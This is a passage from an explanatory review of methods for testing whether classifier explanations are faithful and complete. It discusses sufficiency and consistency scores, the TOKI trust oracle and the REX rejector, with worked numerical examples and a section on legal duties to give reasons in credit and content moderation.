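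That choice favours the model. If it added "awful" to every alternative review, the outputs would match even though the explanation never mentioned the word. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient. The scores were only weakly related to the model's size, its accuracy and the entropy of its output, a measure of uncertainty. Where researchers could also test for a specific feature they suspected, the results agreed with SCSuff, which does not require them to suspect one in advance.

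Nguyen and colleagues also examined the hidden states, the numbers that the network computes internally, at the final token. From these they could predict which explanations would have the highest and lowest SCSuff scores, so the hidden states contain some information about whether an explanation is complete. This prediction could be used for flagging, because the hidden states are available after a single run, while computing SCSuff directly requires generating and labelling many texts. A system could attach a warning when the predicted score is very low, or a rejector could take the predicted score into account.

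Such a flag would require access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. The reported result covers only the two ends of the scale, so explanations in the middle would need a different test or a default rule. Since sufficiency had little to do with accuracy, the flag would indicate an incomplete explanation, which is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

### Whether an explanation supports the label

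An explanation should at least count in favour of the label it explains. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give an example in which the language model GPT-4 had to explain why a hotel review was genuine and why the same review was fake. Both explanations relied on the review's very positive language. Each sounds plausible alone, but neither shows why the review belongs in one class rather than the other.

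Their measure, prediction-explanation consistency, uses the weight of evidence, a statistical quantity for how much a piece of evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If $q$ is the question with the review, $a$ the label the model chose, $\neg a$ the other label and $e$ the explanation, then

$$C(e) = \log\frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)},$$

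where $M$ is the probability that the model gives to a label. The second term is the log-odds of the label before the model reads its own explanation, and the first is the log-odds afterwards. Suppose the probability of "fake" is 0.80 at first, which is odds of 4 to 1. If it rises to 0.90, the odds become 9 to 1 and the score is log(9/4) = 0.81. If it falls to 0.70, the score is −0.54, and the explanation has weakened the case for its own label.

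Zhao and Daumé tested versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Yi 1.5 on 1,600 hotel reviews and 2,000 Amazon product reviews, half of them fake. The original models could barely tell real reviews from fake ones, so the researchers first fine-tuned them. The fine-tuned models reached F1 scores of 94 and 93 per cent on the validation reviews. Between 62 and 86 per cent of the models' explanations were inconsistent with their predictions.

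Zhao and Daumé regard an inconsistent explanation as necessarily unfaithful. The principle is reasonable, but their score is an imperfect measure of inconsistency. A model that is 99 per cent sure of a label has little room to become surer. If it is 97 per cent sure after reading the explanation, the score is −1.12, although the explanation may contain nothing in favour of the other label. The fine-tuning also taught the models to label reviews without explanations, so adding one makes the input unfamiliar and could shift the probability in either direction. An irrelevant paragraph of the same length would be a useful control.

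The measure can also be used to train models. For each review, Zhao and Daumé generated 80 explanations and trained the model to prefer the most consistent tenth over the least consistent tenth. Consistency improved by 43 to 292 per cent. To see whether faithfulness improved too, they trained a second model to imitate the first using the first model's explanations, then compared the two models' labels on new reviews. Faithfulness measured this way improved by only 1.5 to 9.7 per cent.

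### Whether an explanation helps to predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They wanted a test that still works on current models. Older tests often planted a misleading hint in the question, such as a professor's opinion, and checked whether the explanation mentioned its influence. They explain in a summary of their work that recent models rarely follow such hints, so there is usually no influence for the explanation to mention.

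Their test starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model decides that a patient has no heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason, an observer would expect a different answer for a patient of another age. The observers in the study were five other language models. Each saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes:

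$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 errors per hundred predictions, a gain of 30 per cent.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the second question was a real case that differed from the first in at most two attributes. All 18 models they tested, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, gave explanations that helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The gain increased with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

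Explanations misled every observer in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and about 6 to 9 per cent for the commercial models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Average gains varied by dataset, from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes.

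Mayne and colleagues then replaced each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain was smaller in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they interpret as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those of other models. Explanations from models with no access to the internals of the model being explained therefore provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. Much of what helps the observers may be general knowledge, such as which symptoms point to heart disease.

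The inputs are also short descriptions made from tables, each with a limited number of attributes, so an explanation that names two of them leaves few others to consider. A film review offers many more possible reasons for a label, and the main results don't show how well self-explanations would predict labels for such text.

### How one explanation can pass and fail

These results may look contradictory, but one explanation can do well on some tests and badly on others. Suppose a language model labels a review negative and explains that the acting is wooden. The label really depends on both the acting and the reviewer's rating. These are invented probabilities for four versions of the review, the first being the original:

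| Acting | Rating | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| wooden | 3 out of 10 | 0.95 |
| wooden | 8 out of 10 | 0.60 |
| superb | 3 out of 10 | 0.40 |
| superb | 8 out of 10 | 0.05 |

Changing "wooden" to "superb" turns the label positive, so the explanation passes the counterfactual check. It also helps an observer predict the labels of the other three versions. An observer who knows only that the original was negative might guess "negative" for all three and be right once. With the explanation, the observer would guess "positive" whenever the acting is superb and be right all three times.

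The explanation is still insufficient because it leaves out the rating. If the model wrote alternative reviews that mention wooden acting, half with each rating, the average probability of "negative" would be 0.775 instead of 0.95. The explanation could also fail the consistency measure. If the probability of "negative" fell from 0.95 to 0.93 after the model read the explanation, the score would be −0.36.

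The same reasoning helps explain the conflicting findings about model size. Large models have the rewriting skill needed to change a label, but sufficiency requires an explanation to include everything that matters, and short answers from models of any size tend to omit something. The studies also used different models and tasks, which may account for some of the disagreement. All of these tests evaluate an explanation by how the model, or an observer predicting the model's output, responds to further text, and none traces the computation inside the network.

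### One model explaining another

A language model can also explain a separate classifier, about which it has no privileged knowledge. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to explain a classifier they had fine-tuned from BioLinkBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text. It classified medical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. They chose 200 papers, spread evenly over the range of the classifier's probabilities so that difficult cases were well represented.

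GPT-4o could mask any tokens and see the classifier's new output. It first masked each token separately, about 400 per paper, and then tried 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten rounds, with access to all earlier results. Finally, it scored every token, 20 at a time. In one version it received only the positions of the tokens, and in the other it also received the tokens themselves and the criteria for rigour.

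Zhou and colleagues compared these attributions with SHAP and integrated gradients. They masked the tokens with positive scores in order of importance and averaged the fall in the probability of "rigorous". For tokens with negative scores, they averaged the rise. Higher values are better in every column.

| Explainer | All tokens | Tokens with positive scores | Tokens with negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
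| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o did far worse than the two established methods, SHAP and integrated gradients. Its scores had almost no correlation with theirs (an absolute value of at most 0.032, compared with 0.367 between the two established methods). It treated "pilot" as evidence of rigour, while the other two methods treated it as evidence against. It was also the slowest method and cost about one US dollar per paper.

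The negative values in the last column mean that masking supposed evidence against rigour made the paper look less rigorous. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had confused the signs, but reversing them made the overall scores worse. With either set of signs, masking either group of tokens lowered the probability of rigour. This would happen if removing almost any text made a paper look less rigorous, and the classifier gives an input with no words only an 11.7 per cent probability. GPT-4o's small positive score may therefore be no better than chance, but the study did not include a random explanation for comparison.

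GPT-4o had the information to give a better answer. It nearly always defined importance as the change in probability after masking, and it had the result of masking each token on its own. Copying those results would have produced leave-one-out attributions, which a short program can compute without error. Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to turn many such measurements into accurate scores. Their experiment supports this for one version of GPT-4o from November 2024 with one set of instructions, which is too little for a conclusion about language models in general. They also did not score leave-one-out attributions from the same measurements. In Atanasova and colleagues' tests, that method barely beat random scores for BERT on short texts, so even perfect copying might not have matched SHAP.

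The task was also much harder than the one in Mayne and colleagues' study, where models explained each other almost as well as themselves. In that study, a few sentences about familiar attributes were enough to help an observer, whereas GPT-4o had to produce roughly 400 scores per paper, many of them for fragments of words. LIME-LLM avoids this problem by using a linear model to compute the scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work could similarly have a language model base its written explanation on scores from SHAP or integrated gradients.

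## How TOKI flags predictions that rest on unrelated words

TOKI is a program that checks whether the words behind a text classifier's label are related to that label. Lam and colleagues published it in July 2025 as a tool for software testing, where an "oracle" is a procedure that decides whether a test result is acceptable. An ordinary accuracy test checks only whether a label is correct. TOKI examines predictions already known to be correct and marks some of them as untrustworthy.

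One of the researchers' examples is an Amazon review that a classifier correctly labelled negative. The words that contributed most to the label were "back", "the", "anything" and "through", none of which has an obvious connection with a bad opinion. A person who read the explanation would probably doubt that the classifier could do as well on other reviews. TOKI automates that judgement in five steps:

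1. It runs an explanation method such as LIME on a sample of the training texts and averages each word's importance for each class, which produces a pool of words for every class.
2. It uses word embeddings, which give words with similar meanings similar vectors, to find the words in each pool that are related to the class. These are the keywords.
3. It runs the explanation method on the prediction under test and extracts the top words, usually ten.
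4. It looks up similar words in the pool to decide whether each top word is related to the predicted class. Six embedding models vote on the decision.
5. It accepts the prediction as trustworthy if it rests mainly on related words, and otherwise flags it.

The first two steps run only once per classifier. They depend on a distance threshold, which Lam and colleagues set at 0.3. At thresholds above 0.6, TOKI treated every word as a keyword and accepted too much.

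TOKI's predecessor, TOWER, also used explanations and word embeddings to judge whether a prediction was trustworthy. The main change is the search for keywords. Lam and colleagues tested a version of TOKI without this search, which compared the top words directly with the name of the class. On HateXplain posts, this version accepted only 1.4 per cent of the trustworthy predictions, compared with 96.1 per cent for the full method. Many words that are good evidence for a class are not close in meaning to its name.

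### The evaluation and the 142 per cent

The evaluation used about 6,000 predictions (5,854 exactly) with labels based on human judgement, in four sets:

| Texts | Predictions | Trustworthy | Basis of the trust label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup messages | 358 | 86.9% | crowdworkers guessed the class from a text with its top words highlighted |
| Posts about the causes of mental health problems (CAMS) | 1,945 | 62.0% | at least half the explanation's words were in the human rationale |
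| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 3,306 | 90.8% | the same |
| Product and film reviews, news, questions and emotions | 245 | 92.2% | three trained people read the prediction and its LIME explanation |

People judged individual predictions only in the first and last sets, which contain about a tenth of the total. In the other two, a formula compared explanations with rationales that annotators had marked for a different purpose.

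Lam and colleagues compared TOKI with a baseline that flags a prediction whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.9. The table gives TOKI's results with LIME, then the baseline's. Accuracy here refers to the trust verdict, since the classifier's labels are taken as correct.

| Texts | Accuracy | Untrustworthy predictions caught | Trustworthy predictions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroups | 93.0%, 77.1% | 63.8%, 34.0% | 2.6%, 16.4% |
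| CAMS | 87.8%, 61.5% | 77.5%, 73.2% | 5.9%, 45.7% |
| HateXplain | 93.3%, 64.0% | 66.1%, 60.5% | 3.9%, 35.5% |
| Mixed set | 92.2%, 86.1% | 73.7%, 10.5% | 6.2%, 7.5% |

The paper's abstract gives TOKI's accuracy as 142 per cent higher than the baseline's, but these scores rule that out. The baseline's lowest accuracy was 61.5 per cent, and a 142 per cent increase would raise it to 149 per cent. Weighted by the size of each set, TOKI's accuracy was 91.4 per cent and the baseline's 64.9 per cent, a relative gain of 41 per cent. The published figure may be the ratio of the two accuracies, about 141 per cent, mistaken for an increase.

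Accuracy is also a poor measure here because most of the predictions are trustworthy. A program that labelled every prediction trustworthy would be right 81.1 per cent of the time overall, well above the confidence baseline. On the mixed set, it would be exactly as accurate as TOKI, which caught 14 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions but wrongly flagged 14 of the 226 trustworthy ones.

The last two columns of the table are more informative. On HateXplain, TOKI found about 201 of the 304 untrustworthy predictions and raised about 117 false alarms. The baseline found almost as many, 184, but raised about 1,066 false alarms, so TOKI's advantage there is mostly that it flags fewer sound predictions. Lam and colleagues chose both thresholds using the same benchmark, so either method might do somewhat worse on new data.

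### Confidence as a warning sign

Classifier confidence did not separate trustworthy predictions from untrustworthy ones well. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, between 76 and 94 per cent were trustworthy, depending on the set. Below 0.8, the range was 51 to 91 per cent. A rejector that withheld low-confidence labels would therefore withhold many that rest on sensible words and still output some that rest on words like "the" and "through".

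Low confidence is a weak warning sign of an untrustworthy prediction on three of the datasets and almost useless on the fourth. A coin toss would average 50 per cent across the share of untrustworthy predictions caught and the share of trustworthy ones accepted. The confidence baseline averaged 64 per cent on CAMS, 63 on HateXplain, 59 on the first set and 52 on the mixed set. Lam and colleagues conclude that confidence is unsuitable for judging trustworthiness, which is a slightly stronger claim than their figures support.

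There is a simple reason why it can't be a strong one. Confidence reflects how clearly the input points to a class according to the patterns that the classifier has learned, and a shortcut can point very clearly. Better calibration, meaning a closer match between confidence and accuracy, does not change this. Researchers usually measure it with the expected calibration error, which sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

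$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A classifier that is 95 per cent confident and right 95 per cent of the time has a calibration error of zero, even if it gets every correct label from a shortcut that holds in the test data.

Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for such cases in five language models fine-tuned on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as driven by a shortcut if the three words ranked highest by integrated gradients included words strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. On AG News, BERT had a calibration error of only 0.01, but 97 per cent of its predictions met this definition.

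However, the definition is broad enough to count "awesome" as a shortcut to a positive label, although the word is a good reason for one. TOKI checks meaning to try to separate such words from unrelated ones, which word counts cannot do. Bihani and Rayz also report that better-calibrated models tended to rely more on shortcuts, but the pattern varies by task. BERT had the most shortcuts on both the grammar sentences of CoLA and a set of questions sorted by type, but its calibration was the best on CoLA and by far the worst on the questions.

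They separately identified predictions whose shortcuts consisted only of function words and punctuation, like the words behind the Amazon label. These predictions were more common for hateful and ironic tweets than for news topics or film reviews.

### When the explanation is wrong

TOKI measures plausibility by comparing the explanation with the class. It doesn't check whether the classifier used the highlighted words, so its assessment of the classifier is reliable only if the explanation is faithful. If a classifier labels a review negative because of a run of full stops, but LIME assigns most of the importance to "disappointing", TOKI would accept the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide shortcuts in this way. Self-explanations from language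 models would be a particularly risky input. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which people often found them persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

The opposite mistake is also possible. "Back", "the", "anything" and "through" may have topped the list because of noise in LIME's sampling, while the classifier relied on the reviewer's complaints. These words may also have come from meaningful phrases. "I want my money back" and "I couldn't get through it" are clear complaints, but if the attribution splits them into words, TOKI may evaluate only "back" and "through".

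Lam and colleagues recognise that unfaithful explanations could affect their results, and they ran TOKI on the same classifiers with three explanation methods (LIME, leave-one-out and gradients). The results differed widely. On CAMS, TOKI wrongly flagged 5.9 per cent of trustworthy predictions with LIME and 37.8 per cent with leave-one-out. On film reviews and newsgroup messages, it caught 64 per cent of the untrustworthy predictions with LIME and 39 per cent with each of the other two methods.

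The benchmark favors explanations that look right to people, so this result does not show that LIME was the most faithful of the three. In the mixed set, the judges had also seen LIME's own explanations before they decided. They often rejected a prediction when unrelated words had much higher scores, which is nearly the rule TOKI applies. The evaluation is good evidence that TOKI can imitate people reading an explanation, but it does not independently check what the classifier did.

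Repeating the explanation would at least reveal unstable verdicts, and it is worth doing even when the classifier is highly confident. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) studied classifiers for tabular data and found that the SHAP rankings for some highly confident predictions differed between runs about as much as random rankings. Many of the SHAP scores for these predictions were small and close together, so slight fluctuations changed the order. If the same happens with text, a second run could produce different top words and reverse TOKI's verdict even though the prediction hasn't changed.

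### Related words that are still shortcuts

A faithful explanation made up of related words can also hide a problem. In sentence-pair data, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times higher when "never" appeared. Their editing test showed that BERT relied on negation in the second sentence. Because negation is close to contradiction in meaning, TOKI could well accept "never" as a keyword, even though a sentence containing it can just as easily agree with the one before it.

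Names of groups raise the same difficulty in hate speech detection. In the Civil Comments data, Ravuru and Srivastava identified ten patterns associated with toxicity, six of which contained words for religious, ethnic or other identities. When they tested the ten patterns together, both BERT and RoBERTa relied on them. BERT's accuracy averaged 92.6 per cent but was only 59.0 per cent for the worst combination of label and identity. Embeddings learned from ordinary text may place group names near words about hatred, and HateXplain's annotators often marked the names as reasons for the label. A prediction that rests on a group's name can therefore pass both TOKI's check and the benchmark's.

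Training classifiers to have more plausible explanations does not reliably solve this. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared training objectives for doing so on image classifiers with planted shortcuts. The objectives that improved plausibility most were not the ones that most clearly reduced reliance on the shortcut. Whether the same holds for text is an open question.

### Which words are related to "false"?

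The relatedness test assumes that each class has its own vocabulary. This is reasonable for "sport" or "negative", because articles about sport mention matches and unhappy customers use words of complaint. But "false" describes how a text relates to the facts, so a made-up report of a bridge collapse would use much the same words as a true one.

Words close to "false" in meaning, such as "hoax", mostly occur in texts that discuss a falsehood. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) examined a model that checks claims using written justifications. After the researchers masked words that gave away the verdict, justifications for refuted claims still contained terms such as "hoax", "satire" and "fake news". The model followed those justifications 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 26.6 per cent for justifications that supported a claim. A relatedness test could work on such texts, but it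 would mainly confirm that the model had repeated someone else's verdict.

Fake news articles rarely contain words related to truth, so TOKI would probably flag most correct "false" labels from a classifier that sees only the article. Many of these flags would be justified, because such classifiers often rely on recognising the publisher. But TOKI would also flag a classifier that used the fact that the bridge was still standing and gave "bridge" and "collapse" the highest scores, so a flag would not show whether the classifier had used facts or a shortcut. TOKI could also miss some shortcuts. For example, it might accept "Reuters" as a keyword for "real news" because the word is related in meaning to news.

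*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that models trained on the claims in SciFact, a fact-checking dataset, without the evidence, did much better than chance. The likely cause is a pattern in the wording of the claims, and people wrote the negated ones by hand. If "not" is more common in false claims, a classifier can learn to associate it with "refuted", and a test of meaning might not flag the prediction because negation and refutation are related.

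### Predictions that may be wrong

TOKI's verdict applies to correct predictions, but users of a deployed classifier don't know which predictions are correct. The benchmark doesn't show how TOKI treats errors, and some errors rest on highly relevant words. For example, a classifier that labelled "The film is never dull and never slow" negative because of "dull" and "slow" would easily pass TOKI's check. Bihani and Rayz give a real case from AG News, in which a classifier labelled a report on American relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as Business instead of World. If "oil" was the main reason, as seems likely, TOKI would have had no basis for flagging the mistake, because the word is related to business.

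A missing flag therefore does not show that a label is right. A developer with labelled test data can use TOKI more safely, alongside the accuracy figure. If a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test reviews correctly and TOKI flags 200 of those, the developer has reason to examine the 200 explanations before release.

TOKI's running time also makes it better suited to use before release. With LIME and 5,000 altered texts per prediction, TOKI took about 141 seconds for each HateXplain post on a laptop. Leave-one-out reduced this to about 1.5 seconds, but TOKI then caught 54 per cent of the untrustworthy predictions instead of 66 per cent, and wrongly flagged more than twice as many trustworthy ones.

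## How REX withholds predictions that cannot be explained well

REX (REjector of low-quality Explanations) withholds both the prediction and its explanation when the explanation seems poor, whereas TOKI marks a suspect label but leaves it in place. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) developed REX in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* because ordinary rejectors screen only for likely errors and would accept a confident, accurate prediction that rests on a shortcut.

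Let $f(x)$ be the prediction for an input $x$ and $e(x)$ the attribution that explains it. REX applies the reject option to a quality score $Q(x)$ for the explanation, with a threshold $\theta$:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \bigl(f(x),\, e(x)\bigr) & \text{if } Q(x) \ge \theta,\\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

TOKI judges explanations by a fixed rule about the meaning of words, whereas REX learns $Q$ from explanations already labelled good or poor.

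### What the rejector learns from

The rejector receives the attribution, which has one score per feature, and two measurements of it. The first is stability, which the developer measures by running the explanation method ten times on the same input and averaging the correlations between the resulting explanations and the original one.

The second is faithfulness, which combines counterparts of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If $S$ is the average change in probability from altering the features with a score of zero, and $N$ the average change from altering the others, then

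$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}, \qquad a = \exp(-S), \quad b = 1 - \exp(-N).$$

For example, if $S = 0.05$ and $N = 0.40$, then $a$ is 0.95, $b$ is 0.33 and the faithfulness is 0.49. The highest possible faithfulness is 0.77, because a probability can change by at most 1.

Each training explanation also needs a label, 1 for good and 0 for poor. Stradiotti and colleagues intend the labels to combine measurements such as these with expert judgement, because no formula can measure whether an explanation satisfies its users.

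Experts can also flag individual features whose scores look wrong, and REX uses these flags to create extra training examples. For instance, if an expert accepts the explanation of a loan decision but flags the score for "postcode", REX makes copies of the explanation with slightly different postcode scores. It labels them all good because the expert accepted the explanation despite the error. If the expert rejects the explanation, REX varies only the unflagged scores and labels the copies poor because the flagged error remains. The copies keep the original faithfulness and stability values, although strictly these should be recalculated when scores change. This step raised AUROC by at most 0.04 in the main tests, so a developer without such flags would lose little.

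The rejector is a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes. It learned from about 800 labelled explanations in four of the five main tests and about 385 in the fifth.

### Choosing the threshold

A developer can set $\theta$ to produce a fixed rejection rate, such as one that matches the number of cases the available staff can decide themselves. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 200 of them have poor explanations. REX withholds the 100 with the lowest quality scores, of which 60 have poor explanations and 40 have good ones. That leaves 140 poor explanations among 900, so their share falls from 20 to 15.6 per cent. Withholding 100 predictions at random would leave the share at about 20 per cent, and a perfect rejector would reduce it to 11.1 per cent.

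Stradiotti and colleagues' other suggestion is to match the rejection rate to the share of poor explanations in the training data. In the example, REX would then withhold 200 predictions.

### Results on five datasets

The main tests used linear classifiers and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP. Stradiotti and colleagues compared REX with four simpler rejectors. The first withholds a prediction when its confidence is low, the second when the input is far from the training examples, and the third when the explanation is unlike earlier ones. The fourth adapts PASTA, a measure trained to predict how people rate explanations. The table gives the AUROC for ranking good explanations above poor ones.

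| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Poor explanations | REX | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iknl | whether a breast cancer patient needs surgery | 33% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| sleepstage | whether a person is asleep or awake | 60% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| celeba | gender, from a list of facial attributes | 33% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| adult | whether a person has a high income | 27% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
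| compas | whether a person will reoffend | 43% | 0.99 | 0.75 |

REX ranked first on all five datasets. Its weakest result was on iknl, where the classifier itself was barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 55 per cent. The second way of choosing a threshold would withhold 43 per cent of the predictions on compas and 60 per cent on sleepstage. With so many poor explanations, replacing the classifier would make more sense than withholding its predictions.

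The confidence rejector scored 0.62 on iknl, 0.58 on adult and 0.24 on sleepstage. The rejector for unfamiliar inputs scored 0.61, 0.63 and 0.54 on the same datasets. Stradiotti and colleagues conclude that confidence and novelty are only weakly related to the quality of explanations. Most of these figures support that conclusion, but 0.24 is far from chance. On sleepstage, more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations, so a rejector that withheld the most confident predictions would have scored 0.76, almost the same as REX.

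### Labels computed from the rejector's own inputs

These results are less impressive than they look because no person rated the explanations. A program labelled an explanation good only if it was plausible and was not among the least faithful 10 per cent or the least stable 10 per cent. To define plausibility, the researchers listed features that should or should not matter in each dataset and required more than half of them to have an appropriate score. On compas, the list contained only sex and race, which should not matter, so an explanation was plausible only if both scored exactly zero.

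The rejector receives the faithfulness value, the stability value and every feature's score, which together determine the label. A short program with the right cut-offs could reproduce the labels without training. An AUROC of 0.99 on compas therefore shows that the support vector machine learned a simple rule. The simpler rejectors did not receive the faithfulness and stability values, so part of REX's lead comes from the design of the test.

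A developer may reasonably define quality as a combination of faithfulness, stability and plausibility, so the overlap is not a flaw in REX as a product. But because the developer can measure faithfulness and stability for each new prediction, fixed thresholds would be enough for those two. Only plausibility, which people judge, would need a trained rejector.

In a further test, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, replaced the fixed lists as the judge of plausibility, while faithfulness and stability remained part of the label. REX's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.70 on compas, from 0.94 to 0.71 on adult and from 0.90 to 0.79 on celeba, but rose to 0.72 and 0.87 on the two medical datasets. REX still ranked first on every dataset, but its near-perfect scores had depended on the fixed lists.

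The COMPAS rule also counts a faithful explanation as poor if the classifier used a person's race. Withholding that prediction is reasonable, but the developer needs to see the explanation to correct the classifier.

### The football study

Stradiotti and colleagues also collected ratings from people, which avoids the overlap between inputs and labels. They trained a model on 21,337 football shots to estimate the probability that a shot scores. The model used five features, including the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position. They then used KernelSHAP to explain the model's estimates for 1,050 shots from the Italian league.

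The researchers recruited 175 people who watch and play football. Each person saw 30 shots, each shown with a diagram of the players, the estimated probability and an arrow for each feature. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation matched the way they would explain the probability themselves. Five people rated each explanation, and an average below 3 counted as poor.

| Rejector | AUROC |
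|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| Adapted PASTA | 0.53 |
| Unfamiliar explanation | 0.49 |
| Low confidence | 0.46 |
| Unfamiliar input | 0.39 |

REX did significantly better than the others, but its 0.64 is modest. The rejector for unfamiliar inputs would have reached 0.61 if it had been reversed to withhold the most familiar shots. A developer with labelled explanations could discover from the training data that it should be reversed, so the gap between REX and a simple rule may be smaller than it appears in the table.

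Stradiotti and colleagues also excluded many difficult cases from the final data. They removed 26 participants, for reasons such as failing attention checks, and then every explanation on which the remaining raters disagreed strongly. This left 718 of the 1,050 explanations. A system in use would have to decide about disputed explanations too.

On average, participants flagged 1.8 of the five features in poor explanations and 0.7 in good ones, which shows that REX can learn some of what football fans find convincing. But the ratings measure only plausibility, so the study provides no evidence that REX can detect unfaithful explanations.

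### What text would change

All six datasets were tabular, meaning every input had the same features in the same order. The experiments therefore don't show how well REX would work on text.

The main difficulty is that a word's position has no fixed meaning. On compas, the rejector could learn that any score for race is a bad sign because race is always in the same column. In a review, the third token may be "amazing" or "the", so a list of scores is uninformative without the words. A rejector for text would also need the words as input, perhaps as embeddings like those in TOKI, and would probably need many more labelled explanations. When Stradiotti and colleagues gave the rejector the original input along with the attribution, its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.76 on compas and from 0.67 to 0.51 on iknl. They attributed this to the small number of labels.

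Flags would also be less useful for text. A flag on "postcode" applies to every later loan application, but a flag on "through" in one review may be wrong for the next if the word is part of a meaningful phrase there.

The faithfulness measure would also need to change. It separates features with a score of zero from the rest, but many attribution methods give almost every token a nonzero score, so a developer would have to choose a cut-off. Redundancy in the text would then affect the result. With the invented probabilities for the review "The film is never dull and never slow", the formula gives 0.54 for the two occurrences of "never" but only 0.17 for "never dull". REX might therefore withhold the label when its explanation is "never dull", even though that phrase is enough to produce the label. A low value could also reflect the classifier's reaction to gaps in the text.

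Stability is slow to measure on text. At the speed that Patel and colleagues reported for DistilBERT, ten LIME explanations with 1,000 altered texts each would take more than two minutes.

### Legal duties to give reasons

The case for withholding a prediction is strongest where a decision must come with a true reason. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, and it must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

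The duty still stands, but lenders have less guidance on how it applies to AI. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on notices that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The first, from 2022, confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must give accurate reasons, just as other lenders must. The second (CFPB, 2023) considered whether lenders who use such algorithms could rely on a checklist of sample reasons that didn't accurately identify why they had refused credit. A later rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, ended the use of statistical evidence of unintended discrimination under Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues point out that the rule left the duty to send notices in place.

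This duty supports only part of what REX does. An unfaithful reason would break the rule, so a lender has grounds to withhold the model's decision when its explanation fails a faithfulness test. But the rule requires lenders to disclose a true reason even if it seems odd, such as "age of automobile". A rejector trained on what people find plausible might withhold a decision with that explanation because the reason looks irrelevant. For credit decisions, faithfulness should therefore count for much more than plausibility.

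A single faithfulness score would not settle whether a notice is lawful either. The CFPB accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. These invented numbers show how the two can differ:

| | Length of residence | Payment history |
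|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average at or just above the pass mark | 25 | 32 |
| Average for all applicants | 28 | 40 |

Compared with those who narrowly passed, the applicant falls 15 points short on residence and 12 on payment history, so residence comes first. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 18 points on residence and 20 on payment history, so payment history comes first. With many factors, the comparison group could determine which reasons appear in the notice. A notice that the CFPB would accept might fail a faithfulness test based on a different comparison.

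Even if the lender withholds the model's decision, it must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If a person then decides without the model, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If the model's score also contributed to the decision, the notice may have to include reasons from both the score and the person's review.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is closer to text classification. According to the European Commission, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must send the user a statement of reasons that cites the law or term of service behind the decision. This duty comes from Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, and also covers posts that a platform only makes less visible. The statement must also give the facts the platform relied on and disclose any use of automated means, according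 to *Statement of reasons*, a guide by the software vendor Logora.

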